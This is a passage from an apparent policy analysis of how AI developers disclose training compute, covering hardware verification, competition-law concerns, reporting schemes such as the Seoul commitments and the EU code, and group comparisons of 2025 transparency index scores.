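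Hardware checks would intrude less on trade secrets. Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips could show how much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but not what they were computing. More advanced chips could confirm facts about the computation itself. The most optimistic experts estimate that a system rival states could rely on would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The board therefore suggests starting with self-reporting and secure logs.

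Developers can have their claims verified without publishing the data behind them. A chip feature called confidential computing can let two parties run agreed code on each other's private data and see only the result. An inspector could in principle confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing by how much. Rivals would get the reassurance needed for an agreement without learning how close the race is. But this kind of security may not hold against a determined government.

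### Competition law

Companies that discuss such matters with each other face a legal risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to jointly slow the progress of its most powerful models. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reported that lawyers had warned that coordination between large AI companies could count as restricting output, which would break US competition law. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought no exemption was necessary, and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks.

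Reporting a past compute total is much less likely to cause antitrust trouble than agreeing with rivals on the size of the next training run. Publishing the total also looks less like a private deal, because customers and smaller rivals can see it too. Publishing future plans is still risky. A company that announces it won't train anything larger until the summer, and expects its rivals to do the same, may be publicly inviting them to coordinate.

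Developers can share plans more safely in confidential reports to a government than in public, provided that officials don't pass one company's figures to another. Confidential reports also keep rivals from learning how close they are to each other, and that knowledge is the main danger in the race models. This supports dividing disclosures by audience, as Belfield suggested for security details. Developers would publish totals for finished models and give the size and dates of planned runs only to officials.

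Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. The same could happen with disclosure, since large developers wrote the Frontier Model Forum's counting rules. Smaller companies would have less reason to object if a government or standards body wrote the reporting rules.

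## What the schemes have in common, and which developers take part

Governments have written several sets of reporting rules, but only one of them includes compute. The table compares these rules with the academic transparency index and with the training run report that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed.

| Scheme | What developers report | To whom | When | Who checks | Resource figures requested |
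|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Capabilities, limits and safety tests | The public | With each significant new model | Nobody assigned | None |
| Training run report, proposed 2023 | Compute, chips, intended uses, tests | A few officials | Before, during and after training | Three staff, without audits | FLOP, GPU-hours, chips |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 2023 | 100 facts about a model, its making and its use | The public | Once per edition | Researchers, who do not verify the figures | FLOP, hardware, energy, cost, compute allocation |
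| Seoul commitments, 2024 | How they carry out their safety promises | The public, or governments if sensitive | No schedule for updates | Nobody assigned | None |
| OECD framework, from 2025 | Risk management, security, governance | The public | Yearly | OECD staff, for completeness only | Compliance costs (optional, from 2026) |
| EU code's documentation form, from 2025 | Model size, data, training, energy | EU and national officials; some entries to business customers | On request | The AI Office, which can also test models | FLOP, chip-days, energy |
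| White House accord, 2026 | Results of checks on safety controls | The company's own board | From early 2027 | An internal team and an outside auditor | None |

Among the schemes in operation, only the index and the EU form cover training compute. Only the index team asks what a model cost and how the developer divided compute among the teams behind it. Nobody asks for a company's total research budget or the share that goes to safety. On priorities, governments have accepted general statements without figures: "sufficient resources" in Seoul, a tick-box for safety research at the OECD, and "appropriate" staff, money and computing in the EU code.

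Governments that want companies to answer publicly don't ask about compute. The European Commission asks under a law and keeps the answers confidential. The index team asks for public answers without legal backing, and only two of 13 companies gave it a compute total in 2025. A government that wants many signatories has a reason to avoid the question most likely to deter companies, though none has said this is why it left compute out.

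### Ten developers

The next table covers the five Western-led frameworks. It draws on the 2023 and 2024 pledges, OECD reports through November 2026, the European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories, and the current members listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. The last three columns cover the flagship models that the index team scored in 2025, except in Z.ai's row, which covers GLM-5, from 2026.

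| Developer and model | White House | Seoul | OECD report | EU code | Forum | Training compute | Model cost | Compute allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Yes | GPU-hours only | No | No |
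| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | Yes | No | One chapter | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Calculable | Not scored | Not scored |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | No | No | No | Calculable | Chip time only | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | No | No | No | No | No | Calculable | No | No |

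OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to all five frameworks but published none of the three figures. Anyone can use parameter and token counts to calculate the training compute of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which belong to none of the frameworks.

These developers have since released newer models. A row for DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have more blanks than the one for R1, because DeepSeek gave no GPU-hours or cost for V4-Pro's pre-training. The table leaves out Anthropic's 2026 figures on compute spending and safety research because they describe the company rather than any one Claude model.

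A "yes" in the table means that a company joined, whether or not it kept its promises. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, a document on how they would assess and manage severe risks. By June 2026 Mistral and Z.ai had not done so, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A "no" in the table does not always mean that a company chose to stay out. The Forum, for example, picks its own members. The three Chinese developers have not submitted OECD reports, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they are not based in a G7 country. That can't be the whole explanation, because organisations from Denmark, India, Israel and Romania have reported. All three Chinese developers also signed China's safety commitments of December 2024, which the table does not cover.

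### The 2025 index scores by group

The 2025 index allows a more systematic comparison because its team asked every company the same 100 questions. The averages below use the final scores and count xAI as an EU signatory, as Wan and colleagues do. Each cell gives the first group's average, then the second's. The last two columns exclude IBM and Writer, the only companies with full marks on compute.

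| Groups compared | Score out of 100 | Compute points out of 9 | Score without IBM and Writer | Compute points without IBM and Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members / others | 38.4 / 42.1 | 0.8 / 3.3 | 38.4 / 28.3 | 0.8 / 1.3 |
| EU code signatories / others | 45.0 / 33.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 32.2 / 33.8 | 0.5 / 1.8 |
| US companies / others | 43.0 / 35.5 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 31.4 / 35.5 | 0.7 / 1.8 |
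| Open-weight flagship / closed | 50.0 / 34.9 | 3.6 / 1.5 | 38.8 / 29.6 | 2.3 / 0.4 |
| Sells mainly to businesses / others | 68.0 / 28.6 | 5.3 / 1.0 | 52.5 / 28.6 | 1.5 / 1.0 |
| Established firms / start-ups | 41.0 / 40.4 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 30.2 / 35.2 | 1.2 / 1.0 |

Wan and colleagues place the five Forum members they scored in the exact middle of the ranking. In the final scores, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI are fourth to seventh, and Meta is ninth, one point behind DeepSeek. The suggested reason is that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. On compute, the five are far from the middle, with a combined four points out of a possible 45.

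Signatories of the EU code scored 11 points higher than non-signatories, and US companies scored 7.5 points higher than companies from elsewhere. Wan and colleagues attribute most of both gaps to differences in what companies disclose about how people use the models and what policies apply to them. For example, signatories earned 57 per cent of the points for monitoring after release, which includes rewards for reporting flaws and procedures for reporting incidents, while non-signatories earned 20 per cent.

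Signatories also score higher on compute, but only because IBM and Writer both signed. The other six signatories average half a point out of nine, well below the non-signatories. Without IBM and Writer, signatories still lead on monitoring, with 45 per cent to the non-signatories' 20. So most signatories publish more than other companies about what happens after a model is released, and less about the resources used to build it.

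### Did joining make companies more open?

The signatories probably lead because companies with well-documented policies found the EU code easier to sign, not because the code made them disclose more. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after companies had prepared their reports for the index in May and June. Companies could still add information in August and September, but Wan and colleagues do not think the code affected how much they disclosed.

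Companies made the Seoul commitments in the same month that the 2024 index came out, so comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions gives a rough before-and-after test. Seven signatories appear in both editions, and their scores fell by about nine points on average. Of the two non-signatories in both editions, Writer gained 16 points and AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten. These scores don't suggest that signing in Seoul made a company more open, though the questions became stricter for everyone and two companies are too few for a good control group.

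The Forum gave its members a common method of counting compute, which could have made publication easier. Google, a founding member, endorsed the method but still withheld its own figure because of what rivals might infer from it. Other members gave less specific reasons. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33.

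If the Forum shaped its members' disclosures, they should also resemble one another. Some do, as OpenAI and Anthropic received the same mark on 85 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. But Meta matched Alibaba, a non-member, on 75 indicators, and Google, its closest match among members, on only 68.

Part of that difference arises because companies with low scores share many zeros. If points were distributed at random, Meta would match Alibaba on about 59 indicators and Google on about 53. After adjusting for this, Meta is about equally close to both. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

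The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules are enough to explain much of the pattern. The Forum requires members to be able to build and deploy frontier systems at scale and to have "a proven commitment to AI safety and security". Such companies have more trade secrets to protect and more staff to write policies, so they would probably score well on policies and badly on compute even if the Forum did not exist.

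Companies that join one scheme seem at least slightly more likely to join another. Wan and colleagues name 22 of the 23 companies they contacted for the 2025 index. Of the 12 that had signed the White House commitments, which included a pledge to be transparent about safety, five prepared a report, compared with two of the other ten, AI21 Labs and Writer. Five other signatories (Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia) declined to answer the index's 100 questions, and a sixth, Stability AI, did not reply.

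### Customers, open weights and size

What a company sells predicts its total score better than any membership does. Wan and colleagues count a company as business-focused if it offers programmers direct access to its flagship model but has no consumer app on Google's app store. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon meet both conditions, and their average score of 68 is more than twice that of the other nine companies. Only three of the 715 possible groups of four among the 13 companies average 68 or more, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the other groupings in the table.

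Wan and colleagues' explanation is that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safety tests before it buys. This is convincing for the total score but less so for compute, because a customer has little use for a FLOP total. Amazon and AI21 Labs earned three compute points between them.

Open weights matter more for compute. Even without IBM and Writer, open-weight developers score 2.3 points on compute, compared with 0.4 for other developers. But a developer that releases its model's weights may disclose little else. Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 in the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

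Company size seems to make almost no difference to disclosure. The paper gives average scores of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for start-ups, but the first figure is correct only if xAI is excluded, and the paper lists xAI as an established firm. With xAI included, the two averages are less than a point apart. All six established firms disclosed that they train on their own machines. On the other eight compute indicators, they earned 19 per cent of the points and the start-ups earned 21 per cent.

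IBM and Writer both sell to businesses, prepared their own reports, and train models that use far less compute than those at the frontier. These traits ought to make disclosure easy and useful, but AI21 Labs shares them and stopped publishing its compute total. Its case supports the view in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that transparency is mainly a company's own choice, although "choice" here partly covers differences that comparing groups of companies can't explain.

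### How much 13 companies can show

Thirteen companies are enough to disprove a general rule about which developers disclose their training compute. Writer published its compute although its flagship model is closed, and IBM did so although it is a large, established company. Anthropic joined all five Western-led frameworks but earned no point for disclosing compute.

Thirteen companies are too few to measure how much any one trait matters. Repeated random splits of the companies into groups of eight and five would produce gaps in average score with a standard deviation of nearly 14 points, so the 11-point gap between EU signatories and the rest could easily be chance.

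The traits also overlap. Seven of the eight signatories are American, so comparing signatories with non-signatories is almost the same test as comparing US companies with the rest. Seven of the 13 companies volunteered and the index team chose the other six for their importance, so the sample is not random.

### Who answered the AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine companies for its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported.

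All four Forum members in the group answered, but one of the other five companies did. Signing the EU code was a worse predictor of whether a company answered, because Meta and Z.ai answered without having signed it, while Mistral had signed it and did not answer.

The survey's 34 questions cover four subjects: whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. Neither compute nor spending appears in these headings, so Forum members could answer without disclosing the figures they withhold from the transparency index. Their answers could still be awkward, as when OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

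The institute also grades companies on information sharing, but the grade cannot be used to test whether members of the frameworks are more open, because it partly measures participation. Four of its ten indicators are reporting to the OECD, signing the EU code, signing in Seoul and answering the survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B+, and DeepSeek received a D−, although DeepSeek had earned four compute points in the 2025 transparency index and Anthropic none.
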